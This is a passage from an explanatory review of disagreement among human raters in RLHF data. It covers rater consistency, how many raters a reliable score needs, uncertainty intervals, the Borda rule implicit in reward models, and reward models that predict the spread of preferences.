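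Jha also found that experts and crowdworkers didn't disagree more when the two models being compared were close in quality. Their labels differed on 48% of items for the most closely matched models and 51% for the least closely matched. This doesn't rule out near-ties between responses as a cause of disagreement, because a weaker model can still write the better response to a particular prompt.

### Clinicians who disagreed on principle

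*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of a disagreement about standards. Three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to invented messages from people with mental health problems. After discussing the rating scales and practising together for 90 minutes, they scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including empathy, correctness and potential harm.

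Agreement was poor on every factor. The intraclass correlation (ICC), calculated so that one rater being harsher than another counts as disagreement, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. It was lowest for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", or how clearly the AI states its limits. One psychiatrist, Rater C, gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 on this factor, while Rater A mostly gave 3s, 4s and 5s.

In interviews after the rating, the psychiatrists explained why their scores differed. Rater C gave a high score only if the response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, since the AI can't know how isolated a user is or what other help is available. Rater A was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The two could therefore agree on what a response contained and still score it differently. More generally, Rater A put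 avoiding harm first, Rater B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and Rater C emphasised cultural context.

Some of the statistics are weaker evidence than they appear. Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.203, which Jafari and colleagues interpret as some raters scoring low whenever another scored high. But alpha can also be negative because raters use different parts of the scale. If rater A always gives 4 and rater C always gives 2, their scores for the same response always differ by two points, while two scores drawn from the whole dataset sometimes match because they come from the same rater. Similarly, C gave a 2 in 96% of the cases where A gave a 4, but also in 92% of all cases.

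This kind of disagreement might also harm RLHF less than the ICC suggests, because a difference in strictness cancels out if the same psychiatrist scores both responses in a pair. C would call most pairs a tie on boundaries.

Jafari and colleagues also found more disagreement on dangerous topics. On average, each score was 0.60 points from the mean of the three for responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, and 0.46 points for those that risked punishing ADHD-related behaviour. A difference this large was unlikely to arise by chance, but it is small on a five-point scale.

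The paper presents Rater C as having a coherent outlook, partly because C was strict about quality and also gave the highest scores for potential harm. But the methods section says 5 is the best score on every factor, which contradicts the results section's treatment of a high harm score as more harm. If 5 was best, C thought the responses were less harmful than the other two raters did.

The interviews are still good evidence that A and C applied different standards for boundaries. But the study had only one psychiatrist for each outlook, so the difference could come from clinical philosophy or personal habit. Each psychiatrist also rated each response only once, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement on the other factors would persist if they rated a second time.

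### Raters who contradict themselves

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested whether raters agree with their own earlier judgments. Participants compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own past questions, and ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The rate was 74% when they had first called a response "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better".

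With so few comparisons, the difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the overall rate is about 57% to 79%. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some of the 24 changes may have been moves to a tie rather than reversals.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found comparable consistency on a different task. Raters judged how similar two responses were, then saw some pairs again after a long delay and in reverse order. They gave exactly the same score in 16 to 19 of 24 cases, depending on the kind of similarity.

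Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point to decades of survey research in which people answered questions on which they had no opinion. In 1964, for example, Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political question at different times were only weakly related. Ghafouri and colleagues call such answers "non-attitudes" and distinguish them from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems relevant. They argue that if raters also answer without having an opinion, developers should check whether a response reflects a preference before deciding how to average it.

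Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses, and in *PluriHarms* (2026), people in the United States scored how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. The researchers used a language model to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a contradiction when the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found contradictions in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%). For the typical rater, they put the rate at 56% in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms.

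Many of these aren't contradictions. Of the 136 PRISM pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical responses. In the other 71, the rater was scoring two different responses, which can reasonably get different scores. The 56% figure has the same weakness because it also comes from matching prompts without requiring the responses to match.

The PluriHarms rate is also inflated because it includes differences in scores that the researchers expected. All 673 comparisons come from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them Ghafouri and colleagues themselves judged one prompt more harmful than the other. In one of those four, both prompts ask for a story about children abusing a cat, but the second also asks for the cat's injuries and decline over several days. Raters who scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, as expected, still count towards the 36%. The detailed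 results imply about 106 such cases, or 44% of the 240 comparisons that make up the 36%.

The three pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues treated as equivalent give a better estimate. Scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of those comparisons and by more than 30 points in 17%. Even these figures may be too high, since a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. In one pair, both prompts ask how to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, but the first mentions "ignoring alarms" and the second mentions maximising power output. Raters scored the first about 15 points higher on average, so as a group they saw some difference in substance or tone.

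The strongest evidence is 44 cases in PRISM where a person gave different scores to the same response from the same model to the same prompt. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They based this largely on whether the content seemed like something people could have a preference about, so the method partly determined their finding that every contradiction about a greeting was a non-attitude. They selected only cases in which the scores differed, so the cases show that people contradict themselves but not how often.

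### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing inconsistent raters flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. Here they measured inconsistency differently, as the ratio of how much a person's scores vary within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, to how much they vary across randomly chosen prompts. A higher ratio counts as more inconsistent.

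This measure compares scores for different prompts, so it can penalise a rater for noticing differences between them. Suppose a theme has four prompts of increasing severity. One rater scores them 90, 90, 95 and 95, and another scores them 20, 40, 70 and 90. If their scores vary equally across the whole dataset, the second rater has a much higher ratio. Yet the second rater might be the only one of the two who would give exactly the same scores a week later.

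They then split the raters at the median ratio, so "removing inconsistent raters" meant removing half the raters. For each prompt, they repeatedly drew five people and called the prompt harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from all the raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the label for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11.

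These counts are hard to reconcile with 18.6%. Seventeen is 18.6% of about 91 prompts. The two counts add up to 28, which is close to 18.6% of 150 prompts, but then removing the inconsistent half would have flipped only 17 of the 150, or 11%.

Whichever figure is right, the flips have a simpler explanation than missing preferences. The half with lower ratios gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, enough to push prompts near the middle of the scale past 50. Removing the more lenient half of any group would have a similar effect, even if everyone in it had firm views. Ghafouri and colleagues could test their explanation by splitting raters by how consistently they score identical prompts, then checking how the number of flips compares with that from random splits. They acknowledge that it is still unknown whether removing such raters would improve a reward model.

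### Telling the causes apart

The table shows what a developer would expect to see for each cause of disagreement.

| Cause | Rater sees the same item again | Developer clarifies the prompt or criterion | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Often corrects a slip, but may repeat a misunderstanding | Helps only if the rater misunderstood the task | Rater changes the answer after seeing the mistake |
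| Ambiguity | May repeat the choice or switch readings | Raters move closer together | Raters describe different readings of the task |
| Differing values | Usually repeats the choice | Raters still disagree | The same raters take the same side on related items |
| No settled preference | Often changes the choice | Choices remain unstable | Choices change with order or wording, and raters often pick a tie if they can |

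Repeating items is the most useful check for a missing preference, but repetition alone can't distinguish ambiguous instructions from differing values. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of three raters who take "helpful" to mean informative, emotionally supportive or practical. Each could make the same choice every time an item is repeated. Suppose the developer then tells all three to judge only how informative a response is. If they now agree, the original instruction was the problem. If they still disagree about how much information is appropriate, the disagreement more likely reflects values or taste.

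Unstable choices also have more than one explanation, since a rater may have no view or may clearly think that two responses are equally good. *Hidden Consensus* questions what an aggregated preference measures when several responses to a prompt are acceptable. Asking raters whether each response is acceptable, as well as which is better, would help distinguish these cases. A rater can sensibly switch between two responses they accept, but not between accepting and rejecting the same response.

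For a basic check, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between and at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. This many repeats is enough to catch someone whose answers are close to random, but not to rank conscientious raters. If a rater gives the same answer on 14 of 20 repeats, the 95% confidence interval for their true consistency rate runs from about 50% to 90%. Combining the repeats from 50 such raters would give 1,000 judgements, enough to estimate the group's average to within roughly three percentage points.

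## How many raters does a reliable score need?

The mean of several ratings is more reliable than a single rating because averaging cancels part of the disagreement between raters, whatever its cause. A more reliable score is one that a new set of raters from the same pool would come closer to reproducing. A developer can predict how much reliability each extra rater adds. But the same money could pay for ratings of new items instead, and the better choice depends on what the developer wants to learn.

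### The reliability of an average

The reliability of one rater, r, is the intraclass correlation for single ratings, V / (V + E). Here V is the variance from real differences between items, and E is the variance from individual raters departing from the pool's average view. If they depart from it independently of each other, averaging k ratings divides E by k and leaves V unchanged. This gives the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910:

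Rₖ = V / (V + E/k) = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

If r is 0.4, the average of three raters' scores has a reliability of 3 × 0.4 / (1 + 2 × 0.4) = 0.67. Each additional rater increases reliability by less than the one before.

| Reliability of one rater | Three raters | Five raters | Ten raters | Panel size that reaches 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 16 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 6 |
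| 0.6 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 3 |

Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, tested the formula on WordSim-353, a dataset in which 13 people had rated the similarity of 353 word pairs. They collected two new sets of 13 ratings per pair and compared them. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.574 between single ratings from each set and 0.940 between the 13-rater averages. The formula predicts 0.946 for the averages, based on the single-rater figure. Its predictions were also close when based on only two ratings per pair.

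Many researchers who use averaged ratings report only the reliability of a single rater. Wong and Paritosh object that this understates the reliability of the data people use, and they recommend reporting the reliability of the average as well. Reporting only the reliability of the average would hide how much the raters disagree. If a single rater's reliability is 0.1, the average of 100 raters still has a reliability of 0.92. A new set of 100 raters would produce almost the same average, even though they would disagree with each other as much as the first set did.

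The formula also counts the effect of any bias the whole pool shares as a real difference between items. If every rater favors longer answers, adding raters makes the average score reflect that bias more precisely, which improves reliability but not validity. The value of r depends on the items as well as the raters. Adding obviously bad responses to a dataset increases V, so the same raters will look more reliable.

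### Splits that a few raters miss

A score can be reliable across a whole dataset while the votes on individual items remain a poor guide to the rater pool's opinion. If 60% of the pool prefers response A on an item and 40% prefers B, three randomly chosen raters will be unanimous 28% of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³), leaving no sign of disagreement. And 35% of the time, at least two of the three will prefer B, which gives the item the opposite label from the one the whole pool would give it. Five raters are unanimous only 9% of the time, but a majority still prefers B 32% of the time. Reducing that to 5% takes about 65 raters.

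In some kinds of data, raters often split almost evenly. In *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023) had 40 raters judge the safety of the final chatbot reply in each of 990 conversations. The vote was nearly even for about a quarter of the conversations, with 15 to 25 raters on each side. Aroyo and colleagues warn that the usual three to five raters could easily miss such splits. If all 40 raters gave a definite answer, three of them picked at random would all agree on one of these conversations 23% to 28% of the time, and five would all agree 5% to 9% of the time.

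Five raters will usually show that an item is contested, but not how contested it is. Even with ten raters, a 60–40 item can look like a 90–10 one. The 60–40 item gets eight or more votes for A 17% of the time, and the 90–10 item gets seven or fewer 7% of the time.

### How much does majority voting help?

The Spearman–Brown formula applies to averages, and Wong and Paritosh know of no equivalent for majority votes. But if each comparison has a right answer, we can calculate how accurate a vote is. If three raters are each right 72% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote will be right with probability 0.72³ + 3 × 0.72² × 0.28 ≈ 81%.

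Stiennon and colleagues could check this in their 2020 summarisation study because several raters had judged some of the comparisons. Single raters agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the most common answer among three raters agreed with them 77% of the time. The improvement was five percentage points, while the calculation predicts nine.

Shared errors could explain the shortfall, since voting can't correct a mistake that everyone makes. Suppose raters are right 90% of the time on four-fifths of the comparisons and all wrong on the rest. Each rater is then right 72% of the time overall, and a majority of three only 78%. Differences in difficulty have a similar effect. If 44% of comparisons are obvious and the rest are coin flips, one rater and a majority of three will both be right 72% of the time. Dorner and Hardt (2024) point out in *Don't Label Twice* that when some items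 are harder than others, applying the voting formula to average accuracy can only overstate the majority's accuracy.

The researchers' choices were also an imperfect standard, since they agreed with each other only 73% of the time. If each researcher independently gives the right answer with probability a, two of them agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², so 73% agreement implies that a is about 84%. Even perfect labels would then match a researcher's choice only 84% of the time. Under this assumption, a rater who matches researchers 72% of the time is right about 82% of the time, and a majority of three is right 92% of the time. That majority would match a researcher 78% of the time, one point more than the actual figure.

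The raters agreed with each other 72% of the time, which also fits this explanation. Independent raters who were right 72% of the time would agree on only 60% of comparisons, and raters with the shared errors in the example above would agree on 86%. The calculation with imperfect researchers gives 71%. Stiennon and colleagues measured these rates on different subsets of their data, so the close match may be partly luck. "Right" may also mean only what most people in the pool would choose. Still, the small improvement is weak evidence against voting, because much of the benefit would not show up when the answer key is unreliable.

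### More items or more raters per item?

Despite this improvement, Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons. If the aim is an accurate average across many items, the mathematics supports them. Suppose a developer pays for B ratings, with k raters on each item and different raters every time. The variance of the overall average is

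V/n + E/(n·k) = (k·V + E) / B

where n = B/k is the number of items. The result is smallest when k is 1. With a single-rater reliability of 0.4, using five raters per item instead of one makes the standard error 1.6 times as large for the same number of ratings. A second rating of an item only improves the score of that item, whereas a rating of a new item also makes the sample of items more representative.

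Dorner and Hardt prove a similar result for choosing the better of two classifiers that sort items into two categories. If labels are right with probability q and the classifiers' true accuracies differ by ε, the difference measured against those labels averages (2q − 1)·ε. Taking the majority of three labels multiplies this by 1 + 2q(1 − q), which is at most 1.5. Labelling three times as many items instead reduces the random error relative to the difference by a factor of √3, or about 1.73, a larger gain. Their full proof covers large budgets, and for smaller ones they checked nearly five billion combinations of settings by computer. One label per item can stop being best if labelling errors systematically favour the worse classifier, if voting improves the labels in ways that favour the better one, or if new items are expensive.

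*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) reached the same conclusion using real ratings of machine translation. Three professional translators had marked the errors in every system's translation of 181 documents, with 15 systems translating into German and 13 into Chinese. Riley and colleagues simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings, then calculated how often a second study would put systems in the same order wherever the first had found a statistically significant difference. Rankings were consistently more stable in studies with one rating per translation than in studies with two ratings and half as many documents.

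How the work was assigned also mattered. Giving all the translations of a document to the same rater roughly doubled the stability of the German rankings compared with assigning translations freely, because a harsh rater then affected every system's score on that document. The study compared only one rating with two, used experienced raters, and looked at the order of the systems. It doesn't show that one rating is enough to measure how good a system is or how much people disagree about it.

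*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) came to nearly the opposite conclusion for a different purpose. The researchers fitted statistical distributions to real ratings of toxic and offensive posts, then simulated human raters and two models. Model A's responses came from the same distribution as the human ratings, and model B's from a slightly distorted version. Their main metric, mean absolute error (MAE), is the distance between a model's average response and the average human rating for each item, averaged over all items. With 1,000 items, MAE showed a statistically significant difference between the models only when each item had at least 25 raters. For a fixed total number of ratings, having as many as 100 raters per item could work better than having more items.

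MAE needs many raters because random error in an average adds to the measured distance, even for a perfect model. Suppose ratings of an item have a standard deviation of 1, model A's ratings have the same distribution as the human ratings, and model B's are 0.3 points too high on average. With five human ratings and five responses from each model, the error averages about 0.50 for A and 0.56 for B. With 25 of each, the errors are 0.23 and 0.34, so the difference between the models is about twice as large. When Homan and colleagues instead counted the items on which each model came closer to the human average, adding items helped more than adding raters.

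The figure of 25 depends on the distributions and on how much worse B is than A, so it is not a general minimum. In the simulations, each model also produced as many responses per item as there were raters, so some of the benefit came from sampling the models more often, which costs much less than hiring people.

### When the same people rate many items

Homan and colleagues treated every rating as if it came from a different person. But a rater who is lenient about one item is often lenient about the next, and adding items doesn't average this out. Pandita, Welty and colleagues measured this effect in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), using datasets that identify each rater. In one of them, DICES, 123 people judged the safety of the same 350 conversations. The researchers compared drawing new raters for each conversation with drawing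 a set of raters and keeping all of their answers together.

Keeping each rater's answers together made the same difference between models harder to detect. With or without this grouping, 1,000 ratings were enough for a significant result on MAE, but grouping raised the best number of raters per conversation from 40 to 100, which left only ten conversations. In a dataset of toxic comments, where the same people rated batches of 20, the best number of raters rose from nine to 20, and the smallest number of ratings that was enough doubled from 500 to 1,000. For accuracy against the most common label, one rater per comment remained best, but the number of ratings that was enough rose from 500 to 2,500.

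These numbers are rough. The researchers tried at most 100 raters per item, so the best number for DICES could be higher. When they kept DICES raters' answers together, every rater they drew judged every conversation. Adding raters per conversation therefore also raised the total number of people, and we can't tell from the results which of the two helped. A developer who gives each item to a different small group might get much of the same benefit.

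The studies disagree less than their recommendations suggest, because they address different questions. Dorner and Hardt asked which system is better, as did Riley and colleagues, and errors on individual items matter little for that question if they cancel out across the dataset. MAE and measures that compare whole distributions of ratings depend on accurate estimates for each item, and a single vote can't show how divided people are.

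| Purpose | Best use of extra ratings | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Rank systems by an average or majority label | New items | Too few different people |
| Estimate average disagreement across a dataset | A few raters on each of many randomly chosen items | Overlap only on unusually easy or hard items |
| Measure the spread on particular items, or test a model's predictions of it | More raters on the same items | Too few items to represent the dataset |

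Training a reward model doesn't fit neatly into any row. In the earlier research that Dorner and Hardt review, repeated labels helped some simple learning programs when labels were very noisy, but new items helped more when researchers trained language models on labels with realistic levels of error.

A developer who wants both a good ranking and an estimate of the spread can collect one rating for most items and many for a random subset. With 10,000 ratings, for example, 8,000 comparisons could get one rater each and another 200 could get ten. Stiennon and colleagues used a version of this design, drawing 10–20% of each rater's comparisons from a shared pool. The subset can show how much raters typically disagree, but not which of the other 8,000 comparisons they would disagree on.

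### Uncertainty intervals

A published score should come with an interval that shows how much it might change with different raters and items. For a single item, the interval is often very wide. If three of five raters prefer A, the 95% interval for the share of the pool that prefers A runs from about 23% to 88%. If 24 of 40 prefer A, it still runs from 45% to 74%, so even these 40 ratings don't establish which response most of the pool prefers.

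For a whole dataset, the interval depends on how many people rated it. Suppose a new model beats an old one in 60% of 500 comparisons, each judged by one rater. Treating the 500 votes as independent gives an interval of 56% to 64%. But if raters differ in how often they favour the new model, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the interval is wider. With five people judging 100 comparisons each, it is roughly 50% to 70%, and the new model's lead is no longer clear. With 50 people judging ten each, it is roughly 55% to 65%.

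A developer should report the number of raters per item, the total number of raters and how many items each of them judged. "Three ratings per item" could mean that the same three people rated everything or that thousands of people rated a few items each. If the number of ratings varies between items, most items may have had only one even if the average is higher.

A developer can calculate the interval by bootstrapping both items and raters. If every rater rated every item, the developer draws items at random with replacement, draws raters the same way, and recomputes the score from the drawn raters' ratings of the drawn items. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. Resampling only the items shows how the score might change if the same raters rated new items, but not how it might change with new raters. If each item has only one rating, the developer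 can resample raters together with all the items they rated.

Resampling individual ratings within each item is a poor substitute for resampling raters, because it separates each rater's answers and so misses consistent leniency or taste. On DICES, Pandita and colleagues found that keeping raters' answers together raised the p-value for accuracy from 0.019 to 0.045 with the same 5,000 ratings. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the models were equally good, so the increase means the evidence for a difference was weaker than it had appeared.

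The method also fails when there are few ratings per item. Wong and Paritosh used it to estimate reliability from 13 ratings per word pair and got 0.943, close to the 0.940 they had measured. But with three raters and a single-rater reliability of 0.4, it would give about 0.82 instead of the correct 0.67, because the resamples reuse the same three ratings. With one rating per item, every resample is identical and reliability appears perfect. Similarly, resampling a small pool of raters, such as five, will usually give an interval that is too narrow.

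## What does a trained model lose when only the average is kept?

Adding more raters makes an average more reliable, but the average may still be the wrong thing to train on. When raters want different things, a reward model fitted to their pooled votes ranks responses by a voting rule that the developer may not have intended. Its scores also don't show where raters disagreed. Researchers have built reward models that keep some information about disagreement. So far, experiments have given clearer evidence against majority votes and strict filters than against averaging.

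### The voting rule inside a reward model

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to pooled comparisons ranks responses by their Borda count. In an election, this rule gives a candidate one point for every rival that a voter ranks lower. The equivalent score for a response a adds up the shares of raters who prefer it to each other response b:

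Borda(a) = Σ_b P(a beats b)

Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Response | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 1.4 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 |

A is most raters' first choice and wins both of its head-to-head votes. But B has the highest Borda score, because everyone prefers it to C. A reward model fitted to these votes scores B about 0.31 above A, so it predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, although only 40% do. Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards B.

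This happens because the formula has only one score per response with which to explain all the votes. Fitting adjusts the scores until each response's predicted wins add up to its actual wins:

Σ_b σ( r(a) − r(b) ) = Σ_b P(a beats b)

The right side is the Borda score. The left side increases with r(a), so a response with a higher Borda score must also get a higher reward.

B is a defensible choice, since every rater ranks it first or second and 40% rank A last. But the result depends on C, which nobody ranks first. If the developer had compared only A and B, A would have won 60–40.

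The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair of responses is compared equally often, and that the reward model can give any response any score. In the example, A would win if the developer compared A with B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs. Many datasets have only two responses per prompt, in which case the Borda winner is also the majority winner. OpenAI's InstructGPT rankings, which covered four to nine responses per prompt, are closer to the setting of the proof.

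### Strength of feeling and strategic answers

The Borda score also differs from the mean benefit to users. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it depends on where a response falls in each rater's own ranking, so it gives little extra weight to strong feelings. In their example, users of a college admissions chatbot say whether they want information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information slightly annoys the 80% of users with high incomes, at a value of −1 each, but is worth +20 to each of the other 20%. The mean benefit is +3.2, but 80% of users vote against the information, so the reward model learns to score responses higher when they omit it.

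If the information were worth only +1 to low-income students, the votes would be the same but the mean would be −0.6. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, because of such cases, no method can always recover the mean from comparisons alone. They don't claim that the mean is always better, and they warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Borda voting also gives voters a reason to misreport their preferences, a weakness voting theorists have long known. In the example with A, B and C, A's supporters can lower B's score by claiming to prefer C to B. Each percentage point of raters who do this lowers B's score by 0.01. If more than 20% of all raters do it, which is more than a third of A's supporters, B's score falls below A's 1.2 and A wins.

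Siththaranjan and colleagues show in theory that this incentive exists, but they have no evidence that raters act on it. To do so, a rater would have to guess how others will vote, and someone paid to compare responses usually has little stake in the outcome. The risk is probably greater when a developer trains on feedback from users, who might organise to change how a model treats a topic they care about.

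### Predicting a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's judgement but that the reward model doesn't receive as input, such as who the rater is. Their method, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of scores for each response. One version outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and fits them with

P(A beats B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) )

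where Φ, the cumulative bell curve, takes the place of σ in the Bradley-Terry formula. Another version, called categorical, outputs a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores.

The researchers tested both on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. For half the comparisons, raters chose the more helpful response, and for the other half they chose the less harmful one. The reward models did not receive information about which criterion the raters used. The researchers then gave the models pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into producing harmful content.

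| Reward model | Training comparisons | Prefers the harmful response | Matches raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, ranking by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, ranking by 1st percentile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, ranking by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
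| Categorical, ranking by 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The new models, which predict a range of scores, improved on the standard model when the researchers ranked responses by the 1st percentile, a score near the bottom of that range. A response that is helpful but harmful has a wide range, so its 1st percentile is low. When the researchers ranked responses by their mean scores instead, the new models preferred the harmful response more often than the standard model did.

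The researchers tested only reward models and didn't train a chatbot with them. The disagreement was unusually clear-cut because it came from two different instructions. A developer who had recorded the instructions could train separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness. When disagreement comes from taste or politics, ranking responses by the low end of their scores might steer a model away from any response that divides people, including good ones.

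The method needs only ordinary comparisons, with one label each and no rater codes. This makes the data cheap to collect, but the method has to infer the spread from data in which no two raters judge the same item. Siththaranjan and colleagues estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from the responses themselves rather than from hidden context. In the mean-and-variance version, this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. The drop correctly reflects the mix of two criteria in the combined data. But the categorical version gave 0.63 for the same helpfulness data, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution. This fits the proof by Fang and colleagues that comparisons alone can't determine both a mean and a variance.

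### Training on every rater's label

Zhang and colleagues used datasets in which several people had judged each item, so they could check predictions against real disagreement. They first trained standard reward models and tested them on 500 new items from each dataset. On HelpSteer2, a model trained on aggregated ratings scored the two responses an average of 1.57 apart when raters agreed on which was better, and still scored them 1.34 apart when raters strongly preferred opposite responses. Training on every individual rating reduced the gap to 0.68 even when raters agreed, so it made the model less decisive in general.

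They then trained models to predict the distribution of raters' labels. Their mean-and-variance model used ties and the difference between slight and strong preferences, which the original method ignores. It also allowed for raters giving similar scores to similar responses. To test it, they measured how often a model ranked a randomly chosen contested item as more contested than one on which raters agreed. Guessing would succeed 50% of the time.

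| Reward model | Spots the contested item (MultiPref) | Spots the contested item (HelpSteer2) | Picks the preferred response (MultiPref) | Picks the preferred response (HelpSteer2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, aggregated labels | 46% | 48% | 66% | 68% |
| Standard, every label | 44% | 49% | 65% | 68% |
| Original mean and variance | 55% | 57% | 53% | 57% |
| Zhang and colleagues' mean and variance | 62% | 58% | 66% | 68% |
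| Distribution over ratings of 1 to 5 | – | 65% | – | 66% |

The new models spotted more contested items with little or no loss of accuracy in picking the preferred response. But at 65% they are still far from reliable, and a developer who used one to find contested items would miss many and wrongly flag many others. Some of the errors may come from the test, because three to five raters can't always show whether a larger group would disagree.

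The original method performed much worse here than in the jailbreak experiment, perhaps because disagreement between individual raters is harder to predict than a conflict between two instructions.

Even an imperfect detector can help a developer decide what to read. Zhang and colleagues used theirs to rank the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges other models' responses, and read the 50 it predicted would be most divisive. In 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and the automatic judge always preferred the model that complied. Another eight prompts were ambiguous. In six of these, one model asked the user what they meant, and that model lost in five. A developer who saw only the average score wouldn't know that the benchmark penalised clarifying questions.

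### Several reward models instead of one

A predicted range shows that people disagree about a response, but not which opinions the same people tend to hold. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) instead train a small ensemble of reward models and give each one a weight. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses A and B, the total weight of the models that score A above B equals the share of raters who prefer A.

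In the Borda example, a perfect ensemble has two models. One ranks the responses A, B, C and has a weight of 0.6, and the other ranks them B, C, A and has a weight of 0.4. Each model has consistent preferences, and together they reproduce all three votes, which no single ranking could do.

The ensemble can be small. Suppose we picked k raters at random and built a reward model from each one's preferences. For a given pair, let p be the share of all raters who prefer A. The share of models that rank A higher would estimate p with an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). With 25 models, the typical error would be at most ten percentage points. Halpern and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, but also that finding a perfect ensemble can be computationally intractable.

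In practice, they train the models one at a time and recalculate the weights after adding each one. The first model learns from the vote shares, and each later model learns from the remaining errors. They built ensembles of eight models for each of four datasets, three rated by people and one scored by other models. Two to four models were enough to beat the best possible result for a single model that awards each comparison entirely to one side. Such a model has a squared error of at least 0.16 on a 60–40 split.

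That is a fairly easy target, because an ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained on vote shares outputs a probability and can also predict a 60–40 split. Comparing the ensemble with that model would show more clearly what the extra models add. Their main advantage may be that a developer can train a different language model on each one. Halpern and colleagues did not do this, but they found that the members of each ensemble ranked new responses differently.

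An ensemble's members don't necessarily correspond to real groups of people. If half the raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, every pair splits 50–50. Every pair also splits 50–50 if half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. Because these two populations produce the same vote shares, an ensemble may reproduce those shares with viewpoints that none of the raters hold.

| Method | Output for each response | Data needed |
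|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | One score | One label per comparison |
| Distributional preference learning | A range of scores | One label per comparison |
| Zhang and colleagues' models | A range of scores | Every rater's label, with the strength of the preference or a rating of each response |
| Pairwise-calibrated ensemble | One score from each of several models | The share of raters preferring each response in a pair |

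None of these methods requires a record of which rater gave which label, so a developer can't use them alone to find out whether the same people are always in the minority.

### Removing contested items

Some developers remove contested items before training because they regard the disagreement as noise. Stiennon and colleagues tried this in their 2020 summarisation study and found that dropping low-confidence labels and raters with low agreement didn't help.

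Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used the same data to test how much raters should agree on the training items. They made four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with a range of agreement levels, and one chosen at random. They trained a reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 other comparisons. The model trained on a range of agreement levels was the most accurate, and the one trained on the lowest agreement was clearly the worst.

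They also compared each model's scores with expert ratings of news summaries. The table shows the rank correlations, where 1 means the model and the experts ranked the summaries in the same order and 0 means the rankings had no relationship.

| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
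| Range of agreement levels | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

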